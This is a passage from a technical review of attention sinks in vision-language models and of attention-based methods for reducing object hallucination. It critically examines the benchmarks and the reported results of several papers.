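| TinyLLaVA-0.5B (Qwen2) | 58.0 → 57.8 | 22.4 → 25.3 | 20.9 → 23.0 | 37.5 → 37.5 |
| TinyLLaVA-3B (Phi-2) | 51.1 → 59.8 | 23.5 → 28.1 | 19.7 → 26.8 | 57.5 → 45.0 |
| TinyLLaVA-3B (Qwen2.5) | 62.5 → 63.6 | 37.0 → 41.6 | 38.1 → 43.1 | 52.5 → 47.5 |
| LLaVA-7B | 62.7 → 62.5 | 25.3 → 22.8 | 20.9 → 18.8 | 42.5 → 57.5 |

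The three smaller models did better on algebra and geometry, as the summary view predicts, but LLaVA-7B did worse. The overall improvement was statistically significant in the smaller models but not in LLaVA-7B (p = 0.14).

The Phi-2 model gained the most, but its baseline looks undertrained, since on GQA it scored seven points below a model a sixth of its size. The separate projectors and new token order accounted for nearly all of its improvement on MME, raising the total from 1,455 to 1,679. Choosing between sinks and other tokens added only three points. When the projectors were separate but the sinks came at the end of the image instead of the front, the score fell to 1,318. This suggests that training benefits from having the sinks early in the sequence, but it doesn't show that their content is the reason.

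### Nearly identical across images

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* reaches almost the opposite conclusion about LLaVA-1.5-7B. It defines encoder sinks as tokens with a norm above 75 in CLIP's final layer. The researchers averaged these tokens within each of 1,000 images, and any two of the averages had a cosine similarity above 0.99. They conclude that encoder sinks are redundant placeholders and report that the language model "largely disregards" them.

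They also compared each token with the language model's input vocabulary. The closest entry to the encoder sinks was the fragment "igh", and the closest to the language-model sinks was "jav", neither of which describes an image. This doesn't refute the earlier decoding experiment, which read words out after the tokens had passed through the whole language model.

High similarity also does not rule out image-specific content. Suppose the sink vector is (100, 7) for every image of a cat and (100, −7) for every image of a dog. The cosine similarity between the two is 0.99, but the sign of the second entry always identifies the animal. As a rule of thumb, the part that differs between images accounts for about 1% of the squared length at a similarity of 0.99 and about 5% at 0.95. A linear classifier can ignore the shared part and use the rest, so the 86.5% accuracy on object classes and the similarity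 of 0.99 can both be correct. However, the language model is less likely to use this information when the vector it receives is nearly the same for every image.

The language-model sinks already have a similarity above 0.95 before the first layer. The language model has not yet acted on them, so the encoder and projector must determine which patches will become sinks, even though the massive activation forms later, in the language model. After the second feed-forward block, these tokens point in almost the same direction as the start token, so they can carry even less content.

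The strongest evidence in the paper comes from deleting the sinks before the first layer. The average score over 12 benchmarks was 52.7 with all tokens, 52.8 without encoder sinks, 52.7 without language-model sinks and 52.8 without either. The benchmarks cover general questions, reading, locating objects and hallucination, but they don't include MathVista or the reasoning half of MME, where losses should be largest if sinks carry information about the whole image. The closest substitute is MMStar, which includes logic and mathematics and where the score fell only from 33.5 to 33.1.

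### Both kinds in one model

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Sinks Help or Hurt*, found 2.6 encoder sinks per image and about seven language-model sinks per layer in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Both kinds received much more attention per token than ordinary image tokens. This agrees with *To Sink or Not to Sink* and contradicts the claim that the language model ignores encoder sinks.

They trained linear classifiers at every layer on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of simple solids. Classifiers using either kind of sink were better than those using five random ordinary tokens at predicting the number of objects, the size of the largest one, and which colors and shapes were present. The advantage was largest for object count, and the information persisted to the last layer. Even language-model sinks, which look uniform, therefore retain some information about the image. The comparison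 has the same weakness as before, because a random patch in these scenes is often empty background.

To test whether the model uses this information, Choi and colleagues rescaled the keys of image tokens in one layer at a time. They multiplied the keys of the encoder sinks by a factor between 0 and 1, and the keys of all other image tokens by one minus that factor. The best setting raised accuracy on fine-grained perception by up to 6.5 points. Every setting lowered accuracy on coarse perception, such as recognizing the type of scene, by up to 4.3 points. They interpret this as a trade-off between global and local information.

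The experiment can't quite support that. The unmodified model uses a factor of 1 for both groups, but the experiment's two factors always add up to 1, so even an equal split halves every image key. The losses on coarse perception could come from the weaker keys rather than the changed balance between the groups. The gains are also inflated, because the best of many settings was chosen using the test questions.

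A trained version avoids the selection problem because a small network in layer 10 learns to set the two factors from the input. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points on MMStar and 2.1 on CVBench, a test of counting, depth and spatial relations. For counting questions, the network learned a factor of only about 0.05 for the encoder sinks. The model apparently answers these questions better by relying on other tokens, even though the sinks contain the count and had their greatest advantage on counting in the classifier tests.

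### A constant signal that every token receives

*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* also describes sinks as carrying a global signal, but in another sense. The paper studies models that take in video, audio and text, mainly Qwen2.5-Omni. It identifies sinks by massive activations, which usually selects one token per layer, such as the first token of the sequence. Most tokens attend strongly to this sink, so its value vector becomes part of nearly every token's output. The researchers argue that this shared addition is a bias that organizes the model's representations. They ran four tests of this idea:

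- They removed attention heads one at a time. Of two heads with similar attention to the sink (scores of 0.76 and 0.78), removing one improved results on both parts of a hallucination benchmark, by 0.9% and 0.5%, and removing the other worsened them, by 3.4% and 0.5%.
- They set the largest entry of the sink's key to zero, which nearly eliminated the attention on the sink. Accuracy fell from 65.8% to 61.3% on one video benchmark and from 54.1% to 48.6% on another.
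- They let the sink attend to the whole sequence, including later tokens. Its output barely changed, and accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.3 points.
- They rotated the head outputs of other tokens toward the sink's value vector, which raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.7 points.

Their method, OutRo, combines the last two interventions. On seven video benchmarks, it improved the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni by 0.2 to 2.2 points.

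The head removals are good evidence that a head can attend to a sink and still be useful. Zeroing the key entry is weaker evidence, because it would also harm a model that uses the sink only to absorb surplus attention. None of these results supports the idea that the sink summarizes the image, because with causal attention, the first token of a sequence can't contain information about a video that comes after it. Its signal is "global" only in the sense that all tokens receive it.

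### How much of the disagreement is real

The main results of these studies are compatible, and much of the apparent disagreement comes from studying different tokens. Kang and colleagues masked sinks in the language model, *To Sink or Not to Sink* is mainly about sinks from the vision encoder, and the omni-modal study concerns sinks that usually aren't image tokens.

The papers conflict more directly over encoder sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where they disagree about how much attention the same kind of token receives. This may be partly because of the layer used to find the sinks. LLaVA takes its image tokens from CLIP's second-to-last layer, while *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* applies its threshold to the final layer, which may select different tokens. That paper also gives no number for attention per token to support its claim that the model disregards these tokens, so the two measurements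 of high attention seem more reliable.

The papers' results on whether the model needs encoder sinks are closer than their conclusions. Deleting these tokens changed little in either paper, apart from a few more wrong answers in algebra and geometry. The finding may apply mainly to older encoders, since the repetitive clusters of image tokens that *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* found with CLIP were absent in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL.

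It is still unclear whether the language model uses the image-specific part of an encoder sink or only the part that is the same across images. To find out, one could replace an image's encoder sinks before the language model's first layer, using either those of an unrelated image or their average over many images, and leave the other tokens unchanged. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced registers with their averages in an image classifier, and accuracy didn't change.

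Ordinary image tokens also carry some information about the whole image, which could hide the effect of the exchange. A further test should therefore repeat the comparison with the sinks as the only visual input, include a condition with no image, and use questions the full model answers well above chance. If the model uses a summary stored in the sinks, an image's own sinks should beat both replacements. If average sinks do just as well, the gains in algebra and geometry came from hiding the rest of the image.

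## The view that misplaced visual attention causes hallucination

A vision-language model hallucinates when it describes something that the image contradicts or doesn't contain, such as a bench in a photo without one. Many researchers argue that this happens because, when the model writes a word, too much of its attention goes to tokens that carry little information, so the image has less influence on that word. The language model then relies more on what usually appears in such a scene.

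Each part of this argument needs different evidence. To show that attention is misplaced, researchers have to find more attention on uninformative tokens when the model invents an object than when it names a real one. They should compare words from similar positions in the caption, because models invent more objects toward the end. To show that less visual evidence reaches the word being generated, they have to measure what the relevant patches contribute to it. Attention weights alone can't show this, since a no-op sink can hold a large weight without displacing anything useful. To show that the model relies on its expectations instead, they have to find that the language model would have predicted the invented object from the text alone.

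Even then, the misplaced attention could be a symptom, since a model that can't make out an object might both attend to the wrong places and guess. The causal claim therefore also needs evidence from an intervention that changes only the attention and reduces hallucination.

### How researchers measure hallucination

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR, the oldest of the common measures. It covers the 80 kinds of object labeled in the COCO photographs. A program finds the objects a caption mentions, using a list of synonyms ("player" counts as a person), and checks them against the labels and captions written by people. CHAIR has two versions. The *object rate* (usually written CHAIR-I) is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image. The *caption rate* (CHAIR-S) is the share of captions that mention at least one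 such object.

In one example, a model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" about a photo with no bench. The caption mentions three objects and one is invented, so its object rate is 33%. A second model correctly wrote that a woman is talking on a cell phone. Scored together, the two captions have an object rate of 20% (one of five objects) and a caption rate of 50% (one of two captions).

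*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, the benchmark of yes-or-no questions that Kang and colleagues used. Each image has six questions, three of them about absent objects. These objects are chosen at random, from the most common objects, or from objects that often appear with those in the image. The version described in *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) has 27,000 questions. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026).

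Suppose a model answers yes for all three present objects and for one of three absent objects. Its accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. Its precision, the share of yes answers that are right, is 75%, and its recall, the share of present objects for which it answers yes, is 100%. The F1 score combines precision and recall into 86%. A model that always answers yes gets 50% accuracy but an F1 of 67%, so F1 can make such a model look better than it is. When the absent objects were chosen at random, the original LLaVA answered yes to 95% of the questions and scored 54% on accuracy and 69% on F1.

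MMHal-Bench uses 96 open questions, which also cover attributes, counts and relations. GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer and rates it from 0 to 6. A rating below 3 means the answer contains a hallucination. A model that invents a red hat when asked what the woman on the phone is wearing gets at most 2, however detailed the rest of its answer is. Most research on attention relies on CHAIR and POPE instead.

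POPE needs only a one-word answer, so it can't detect errors that build up over a long text. CHAIR scores depend heavily on how much the model writes. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", the average length rose from 64 to 91 words and the caption rate from 33% to 63%. A method can therefore improve its CHAIR score by making the model write less. Researchers can detect this by also checking how many of the real objects the model still mentions.

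### Which objects models invent

The oldest evidence supports the idea that expectations fill in what the model doesn't get from the image. Rohrbach and colleagues trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. For a plate of food, a captioning model wrote "broccoli and a fork". The image model had predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, but not a fork, while the language model's first choice for the last word was "fork". Captioning models that hallucinated more generally made errors that agreed more with the language model. The captioning models were small recurrent networks, not transformers.

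Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in four vision-language models from 2023. On average, 42% to 55% of the objects that a model hallucinated in an image were among the ten most common of COCO's 80 object categories. In images with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear with one.

These results show that expectations influence which object a model hallucinates, but not why the model didn't correct its guess from the image. A vision encoder that blurs small objects would produce the same pattern even if the attention worked correctly.

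### OPERA and over-attended words

In *OPERA*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) linked hallucination to over-attended tokens in the model's own generated text. In attention maps of generated captions, every later word attended strongly to certain earlier tokens, often full stops or quotation marks. They called these summary tokens and suggested that the model collects information there, loses some of it, and then relies on the summary more than on the more distant image tokens. Hallucinations often began within ten tokens of a summary token. On 5,000 COCO images, the parts of a caption that came after more summary tokens also had higher CHAIR scores.

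This is a correlation, and a weak one. Later parts of a caption follow more summary tokens because they are later, so anything that gets worse with length would produce the same trend. The ten-token window is also generous. If sentences are 15 tokens long, two thirds of all words fall within ten tokens of the previous full stop.

The method built on this observation, also called OPERA, generates several candidate captions in parallel and penalizes those that attend heavily to one earlier token, without changing the attention weights. To score each earlier token, it multiplies each attention weight that token receives from recent tokens by 50, then multiplies the results together. If five recent tokens each place 4% of their attention on a full stop, the full stop scores 2⁵ = 32. If they each place 1% on an ordinary word, the word scores 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The highest score becomes the caption's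 penalty. If the same token keeps the highest score for long enough, the method returns to that token and chooses a different continuation.

Compared with ordinary beam search, OPERA lowered the caption rate in all four models, most in Shikra (50.4% to 36.2%) and least in LLaVA-1.5 (48.8% to 44.6%) and MiniGPT-4 (30.6% to 26.2%). F1 on POPE rose by 0.2 to 0.5 points in three models and by 3 in MiniGPT-4. Huang and colleagues attribute the small gains to POPE's short answers, in which summary tokens hardly have time to form. OPERA intervenes by selecting among finished pieces of text, so these results don't show that the same text would improve if the model attended differently.

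### Attention at invented words

Three studies from 2026 look more closely at what happens when a model invents something. They disagree about which attention is at fault.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs*, come closest to the claim about visual sinks. They convert an image token's hidden state at each layer into the closest word in the model's output vocabulary. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a patch showing a phone decodes to meaningless words at first and to "phone" after layer 20. A few background patches that receive high attention decode to the same meaningless fragment, such as "kwiet", in most layers. Chen and colleagues call these *inert tokens*.

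To find inert tokens automatically, they first look for suspicious words in 500 COCO images. A word scores highly if it dominates the layers of individual tokens, is common across tokens, and belongs to tokens that receive much attention. An image token is inert if high-scoring words make up a large enough share of its sequence. About 1% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens qualify, and three quarters of those are among the 5% that receive the most attention, partly because attention helped select the words. Inert tokens overlap with the visual sink tokens of Kang and colleagues, but the sink-dimension score misses 43% of the inert tokens.

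Chen and colleagues then compared real and invented objects in the captions of several models. They took the 300 heads that attend most to the image and measured what share of their image attention went to inert tokens. The share was higher when the model wrote an invented object. The argument requires this correlation between hallucination and attention on uninformative image tokens. Caption length is also less likely to explain this result than OPERA's, because a share of the attention on the image doesn't automatically fall as the text grows. But the distributions for real and invented objects overlap, and Chen and colleagues don't report how accurately the share predicts whether a particular object is invented.

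The pattern seen across words also doesn't hold consistently across models. LLaVA-1.5-7B reportedly had the mildest problem with inert tokens of the models compared, yet 48.2% of its captions mentioned objects that weren't in the image, against 28.2% for MiniGPT-4. On POPE, LLaVA did better, with 84.8% accuracy against 76.8% for MiniGPT-4.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, look at text as well as images and describe two kinds of attention imbalance. The first is a single token's share of the attention divided by its share of the information about the next word. The token is over-attended if this ratio is much larger than 1. A token with 20% of the attention and 1% of the information, for example, has an imbalance of 20. The second kind, between text and image, is the total attention on text divided by the total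 attention on the image.

For single tokens, they report that models typically produce at least one badly imbalanced token and then hallucinate within the next 15 tokens. In their main example, the token is a line break with an imbalance of 98, followed by a car that isn't in the image. This resembles OPERA's finding and has the same problem with the window. The result is also doubtful because of the cutoff for bad imbalance, which they set one standard deviation above the average of each caption's highest imbalance. At most half of the captions can contain a token above that cutoff, and only about 16% do if the highest values follow a bell curve. LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated objects in 52% of its captions in the same study, so many of its hallucinations probably did not follow such a token.

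Their evidence on text and image is stronger. They removed LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention heads one at a time and measured how much the probability of invented words fell compared with that of other words. In the 20 heads that mattered most for invented words, text received 5.1 times as much attention as the image. The ratio was 2.4 for the average head and 1.5 for the 20 heads that mattered least. The attention maps of the top 20 heads were also more similar to those of Vicuna-7B, the language model inside LLaVA, with a cosine similarity of 0.81 compared with 0.69 for the bottom 20. Removing a head is an intervention, so the experiment shows that the top 20 heads promote invented words. But the
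 explanation that they do so because they neglect the image is inferred from a correlation across heads.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*, doubt that attention weights can reveal hallucination. In their examples, attention maps for correct and hallucinated words look almost the same. They therefore compute a *saliency* for each attention weight, which is the absolute value of the weight multiplied by its gradient. The gradient measures how strongly a small change in the weight would affect the model's loss on the word it is writing. A weight of 0.30 with a gradient of 0.01 has a saliency of 0.003, while a weight of 0.05 with a gradient of 0.4 has a saliency of 0.02. A sink with a large weight but little influence on the loss therefore has a low saliency.

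They applied this measure to the attention from each new token to earlier text tokens, not to the image. People labeled about 12,000 output tokens from three models as correct or hallucinated. For each one, the researchers computed the saliency of the token immediately before it.

| Model | Correct tokens | Hallucinated tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.47 ± 0.14 | 0.19 ± 0.09 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.66 ± 0.16 | 0.36 ± 0.10 |
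| InternVL-7B | 0.51 ± 0.12 | 0.22 ± 0.10 |

These large differences suggest that saliency could predict hallucination well. The share of hallucinated tokens also fell steadily, from 68–76% where saliency was below 0.1 to 18–28% where it was above 0.9. But the two results are hard to reconcile. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a saliency of 0.9 would be eight standard deviations above the average for hallucinated tokens, so almost no hallucinated tokens should score that high, unless the second analysis uses a different scale. The researchers also grouped tokens only by whether they were labelled as hallucinated. A word that completes a fixed phrase depends on the previous word more than the first mention of an object does, whether or not that object is real.

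The claim that attention weights do worse is less well supported than the claim that saliency does well. The evidence against attention weights comes from comparing maps by eye, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues give no score for how well plain attention weights would sort the same 12,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues did find a difference in attention weights after choosing particular heads and separating out the inert tokens. Averaging over all heads could easily hide that difference.

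Zhang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that a model hallucinates when it loses its connection to the text it has just written. This is hard to reconcile with the usual argument, made by both OPERA and the imbalance study, that models rely too much on text.

### What happens when researchers change the attention

All three studies from 2026 also alter the attention while the model writes, without retraining it:

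- HAVAE, from Chen and colleagues, selects 450 heads that attend strongly to image tokens other than the inert ones. In those heads it increases the attention on every image token, inert or not.
- AIR, from Sun, Li and colleagues, works on the 20 heads that most promote invented words. If such a head attends too much to text, AIR multiplies its attention on text by 0.1 and its attention on the image by 3.5. A second component evens out the attention across individual tokens.
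- LocoRE, from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, multiplies the attention on the most recent output words by 1.15 in LLaVA-1.5. They often combine it with a filter that rejects candidate words with low saliency.

The table shows the caption rate in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where lower is better. The starting values differ slightly because the studies used different settings.

| Change | Caption rate |
| --- | --- |
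| More attention on the image in selected heads (HAVAE) | 48.2% → 18.2% |
| The same, with less attention on inert tokens | 48.2% → 19.0–20.2% |
| Less attention on text and more on the image in 20 heads (first part of AIR) | 51.8% → 32.1% |
| More even attention across tokens (second part of AIR) | 51.8% → 48.6% |
| More attention on recent output words (LocoRE) | 48.0% → 38.4% |

Attention clearly affects hallucination, but over-attended tokens seem to have little to do with it. The second and fourth rows show the two changes aimed at these tokens. Evening out the attention helped by only three points. Reducing the attention on inert tokens did not help and may have done slight harm. Chen and colleagues had expected an improvement, and they also found that masking the inert tokens entirely barely changed F1 on POPE. On captions, they tested the reduction only with HAVAE already active,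 so it might still help an unmodified model. Still, their experiment counts against the idea that inert tokens cause hallucination by drawing attention away from the rest of the image. Identifying these tokens was nevertheless useful for choosing heads. Selecting heads by total attention on the image instead lowered the caption rate to 7.8%, but it also lowered the F1 score for objects in captions from 76.7 to 65.8.

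Part of HAVAE's large gain probably comes from the model naming fewer objects, including ones that were really there. The object rate fell from 14.2% to 3.8%, while F1 barely changed (76.4 to 76.7). If precision is 100% minus the object rate, recall must have fallen from about 69% to 64%. The same calculation shows no loss of recall for the full version of AIR, which reached a caption rate of 28.8%.

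AIR also lowered the caption rate in newer models, from 38.0% to 29.3% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 32.9% to 25.1% in InternVL3.5-8B. The paper's headline figure of 35.1% is AIR's advantage over the next best method in MiniGPT-4. AIR halved that model's caption rate, from 43.0% when unmodified to 21.3%.

However, AIR reverses the imbalance between text and image. A head with 5.1 times as much attention on text as on the image ends up with about seven times as much on the image as on text. The head's attention weights also no longer sum to one, which weakens its overall output. Sun, Li and colleagues had already shown that removing these heads makes invented words less likely, so AIR may work partly by disabling what they normally do. Applying the same factors to 20 other heads would help to separate this effect from that of rebalancing attention.

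LocoRE is the hardest result to reconcile with the usual argument, because it strengthens attention to text and still lowers the caption rate by almost ten points. Shorter captions don't explain this, since the average length was 98 words, compared with 102 for beam search, and recall was the same. But with the filter active, doubling the attention on recent words instead of increasing it by 15% raised the caption rate to 50.2% and cut F1 on POPE to 60.3.

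Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also tried to show directly that low saliency causes hallucination. When they scaled saliency down by up to 80%, the caption rate rose from 35.6% to 56.0%. But the 35.6% was measured with their complete method running, and only the strongest reduction raised the rate above the unmodified model's 48.0%. Researchers calculate saliency from the network, but the network doesn't use it, and the paper doesn't specify what the scaling changed inside the model. If the scaling changed only the values that the filter uses, the experiment shows what happens when the filter fails.

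None of these experiments shows that attention on uninformative tokens keeps image evidence from reaching the generated word, which is the middle step of the argument. Chen and colleagues and Sun, Li and colleagues measured attention weights, not what the relevant patches contributed. Saliency could estimate that contribution, but Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report saliency figures for output words rather than patches. In the *VisiPruner* example, the attention freed by deleting visual sinks went almost entirely to other sinks, not to the patches showing the objects, which is a reason to doubt this step.

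## Methods that move attention between tokens

Masking a visual sink frees some attention, but the softmax sends most of it to other sinks. Methods of *attention reallocation* avoid this by directly changing the attention weights, or the scores they are computed from, so that chosen tokens receive less attention and others more. Kang and colleagues based one such method, Visual Attention Redistribution (VAR), on their idea of a free attention budget. VAR needs no training and no second run of the model. Later papers compare their methods with VAR, although some treat sinks in the opposite way.

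### How VAR works

VAR runs in every layer except the last, which Kang and colleagues leave alone because it seems to have a specialized role. It handles each text token separately, in the question as well as in the answer. For one text token in one layer, the steps are:

1. Discard the heads that place less than 0.2 of their weight on the image.
2. For each remaining head, divide the weight on image tokens other than sinks by the weight on all image tokens. Keep the head if this non-sink ratio is at least ρ.
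3. In the heads that are left, take a portion p of the weight from every sink token.
4. Share this budget among the other image tokens, in proportion to the weight each already has.

VAR identifies sinks by the sink-dimension score, with the threshold of 20. It applies the score to all tokens, so text sinks such as the start token also contribute to the budget. If N is the head's weight on image tokens other than sinks, V its weight on visual sinks and T its weight on text sinks, then

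- non-sink ratio r = N / (N + V)
- budget Ω = p × (V + T)
- new weight of an ordinary image token = old weight × (1 + Ω / N)

Kang and colleagues set p to 0.6 throughout. They set ρ to 0.5 for hallucination benchmarks, 0.8 for general questions and 0.9 for tests of visual detail and spatial relations, so VAR changes the most heads on hallucination benchmarks. The table shows the calculation for an invented head with five tokens.

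| Token | Weight before | Change | Weight after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start token (text sink) | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| Image token S (visual sink) | 0.10 | −0.06 | 0.04 |
| Image token A | 0.15 | +0.27 | 0.42 |
| Image token B | 0.05 | +0.09 | 0.14 |
| Question word | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

The head places 0.30 of its weight on the image, so it passes the first step. Its non-sink ratio is 0.20/0.30 = 0.67, which is enough for the hallucination setting but not for the other two. The budget is 0.6 × (0.10 + 0.50) = 0.36. The weight on each ordinary image token grows by a factor of 1 + 0.36/0.20 = 2.8, and the weights still sum to one.

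In this example, five sixths of the budget comes from the start token and one sixth from the visual sink. The start token probably supplies most of the budget in many real heads too, since visual sinks held only about 5% of the attention in the *VisiPruner* example. Much of the attention that VAR moves comes from text tokens.

VAR mainly amplifies heads that already attend to the image. If the sinks add almost nothing to the head's output, the part of the output that comes from the image becomes 2.8 times as large. VAR multiplies the attention weights of all ordinary image tokens by the same factor, so token A still has three times the weight of token B, and VAR can't redirect a head from the wrong patch to the right one. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the original attention map may mislocate an object.

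The choice of heads matters so much because it limits the factor by which VAR multiplies the weight on ordinary image tokens. With ρ at 0.5, a selected head has at least 0.1 of its weight on these tokens, so the factor can't exceed 1 + 0.6 × 0.9/0.1 = 6.4. Without the selection, a head with 0.90 on the start token and 0.01 on ordinary image tokens would multiply the weight on the image tokens by 55. When Kang and colleagues applied VAR to all heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B, its scores fell to zero on POPE, MME and MM-Vet, a benchmark of open questions. Random answers would get half of POPE's questions right, so the model must have stopped producing usable answers.

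The number of heads VAR selects varies from word to word. In an answer about a Subway sign, it selected more heads for the fragment "Sub" than for the word "in", which the model could infer from the question. So VAR intervenes more strongly on words that depend on the image.

### What VAR achieves

VAR improved all six models on all 16 benchmarks that Kang and colleagues used. The largest gains in percentage points were on MMVP, a test of visual detail, where LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 3.3% to 9.3% and InternVL2-8B from 51.3% to 56.7%. In general question answering, the largest gain was on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, where LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 50.0% to 53.7%. The effect on hallucination was usually smaller, as the table shows for five of the models.

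| Model | Caption rate (CHAIR) | Object rate (CHAIR) | F1 (POPE) | Answers with a hallucination (MMHal-Bench) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.0% → 43.2% | 14.7% → 13.8% | 85.9 → 86.5 | 51.0% → 45.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 20.6% → 17.3% | 6.2% → 5.1% | 85.9 → 86.1 | 44.3% → 42.7% |
| VILA-13B | 31.0% → 29.7% | 8.8% → 8.0% | 84.2 → 85.1 | 44.7% → 42.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 30.5% → 30.1% | 8.4% → 8.2% | 87.0 → 87.4 | 44.1% → 43.5% |
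| InternVL2-8B | 32.4% → 31.8% | 9.7% → 9.3% | 86.9 → 87.5 | 43.9% → 42.7% |

VAR removed the invented objects from about 2% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions and 0.4% of Qwen2-VL-7B's. On MMHal-Bench, Qwen2-VL-7B improved by the equivalent of less than one question out of 96.

Kang and colleagues also report much larger gains in the average rating on MMHal-Bench, for example from 2.36 to 4.26 out of 6 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The 4.26 can't be right if the hallucination rates in the last column of the table are correct. An answer with a hallucination gets at most 2, so if 45.1% of answers contain one, the highest possible average is 0.451 × 2 + 0.549 × 6 = 4.20. The rating for LLaVA-1.5-13B (4.38) is impossible for the same reason, and the ratings for the other models would require nearly every answer without a hallucination to be perfect.

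Another problem is that, by Ngnawé and colleagues' count, nearly all image tokens in the two newest models, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B, pass the threshold of 20. If so, the non-sink ratio in these models is usually close to zero, hardly any head reaches ρ, and VAR should leave the models almost unchanged. That would fit the tiny changes on CHAIR but not InternVL2-8B's gain of 5.4 points on MMVP. Either Kang and colleagues' code finds fewer sinks than their published score does, or some of these gains have another source.

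They also chose p, ρ and the threshold on a random 10% of the questions in some of the benchmarks, and then reported results on all the questions. This could inflate the gains slightly, but it probably doesn't account for all of them, because every value of ρ from 0.5 upward improved on the unmodified model.

Where the budget goes matters more than these settings. In one experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kang and colleagues took the usual share from the sinks and sent it to different places:

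- to ordinary image tokens: F1 on POPE rose from 85.9 to 86.5
- to image and text tokens: 86.2
- to text tokens only: 70.3

They conclude that the model already attends to the text enough. The large loss in the last case also shows that taking attention away from the sinks does not help by itself.

VAR was also compared with visual contrastive decoding, an older method that runs the model a second time on a distorted image and favors words that depend on the undistorted one. Visual contrastive decoding raised F1 on POPE to 87.3 and accuracy on GQA from 62.0% to 66.2%, compared with 63.5% on GQA for VAR. Combining the two methods gave 87.6 on POPE and 67.1% on GQA. VAR alone improves results less than visual contrastive decoding, but it does not need a second run.

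### Other groups' tests of VAR

Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2025) reran VAR on LLaVA-1.5 in *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes* and got weaker results. The caption rate rose from 51.0% with beam search to 52.4% with VAR. The object rate fell slightly, from 15.2% to 14.5%, and the model mentioned more of the objects actually present (79.1%, up from 75.2%). VAR seems to have made the captions fuller, which gives each caption more chances to include at least one invented object. The reported average length rose from 102 to 113, which supports this explanation if the 113 figure is correct.

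*TokenPenalty* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same hallucination figures but gives the length as 103. Xiaofeng Zhang is the first author of both papers, so they probably report the same test.

*TokenPenalty* uses the result to argue that VAR helps with short answers but harms long descriptions, because sink tokens carry context that a long text needs. The pattern is plausible, since VAR also raised accuracy on POPE from 84.0% to 86.5% in the same test. The explanation has less support, because the test does not separate the effect of lost context from that of a tendency to name more objects.

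*Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important*, by Tang, Zhuang and colleagues, reports a third test of VAR, on POPE only. VAR raised F1 by 0.4 points when the absent objects were chosen at random, by 0.9 when they were common objects, and by less than 0.1 when they often appear with objects in the image. Ordinary beam search, which does not change attention, raised F1 over greedy decoding by 1.1, 2.8 and 4.6 points in the same three settings.

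### Spreading attention in the early layers

Zhang, Quan and colleagues appear to take the opposite approach. Their method, Enhancing Vision Attention Sinks (EVAS), copies one head's attention map to all the other heads in an early layer, usually layer 2.

For each head in a layer, EVAS counts the image tokens whose average attention weight from later tokens exceeds a threshold, 0.002 in the best setting. It then replaces the other heads' attention maps with the map from the head with the highest count. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this gives all 32 heads in the layer the same attention weights, but their outputs still differ because each head keeps its own value vectors.

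Zhang, Quan and colleagues call the counted tokens vision sinks, but they use "sink" in a different sense, since a token can qualify while receiving roughly an even share of attention. A head that spread all its attention evenly over LLaVA-1.5-7B's 576 image tokens would give each of them 0.0017. A head counts as dense if at least 15% of the image tokens (87 of them) pass the cutoff, whereas the sink-dimension score flags only seven or eight. A "dense sink head" therefore spreads much of its attention widely over the image, and EVAS makes the other heads do the same.

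VAR and EVAS also operate in different layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, visual sink tokens get their massive activations in layer 2, so VAR has little attention to move before then, whereas EVAS operates only in the first few layers. A model could in principle use both methods.

EVAS was motivated by a pattern in 5,000 captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B, where more heads in the first two layers were dense when the model wrote a real object than when it invented one. This is a correlation and may partly reflect the position of the word in the caption, as with OPERA's summary tokens. The intervention provides better evidence. EVAS lowered the caption rate in LLaVA-1.5-7B from 51.0% with beam search to 36.4%, and the object rate from 15.2% to 9.9%. The model still mentioned 75.2% of the real objects, so naming fewer of them doesn't explain the drop.

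The 36.4% figure somewhat overstates the method's benefit because it is the lowest of 18 settings, which differ in the layer, the cutoff and the number of heads copied. The 12 settings in layers 1 and 2 averaged 41.4%, which is still a large improvement, and the six in layer 3 ranged from 46.8% to 49.8%. A second table gives the baseline as 47.0% instead of 51.0%, which reduces the best setting's gain to 10.6 points.

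EVAS also helped eight other models, by very different amounts. InternVL improved most, from 45.8% to 32.4%. Qwen2-VL went from 25.0% to 23.1%, and an older Qwen model from 45.6% to 44.6%. POPE scores rose by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

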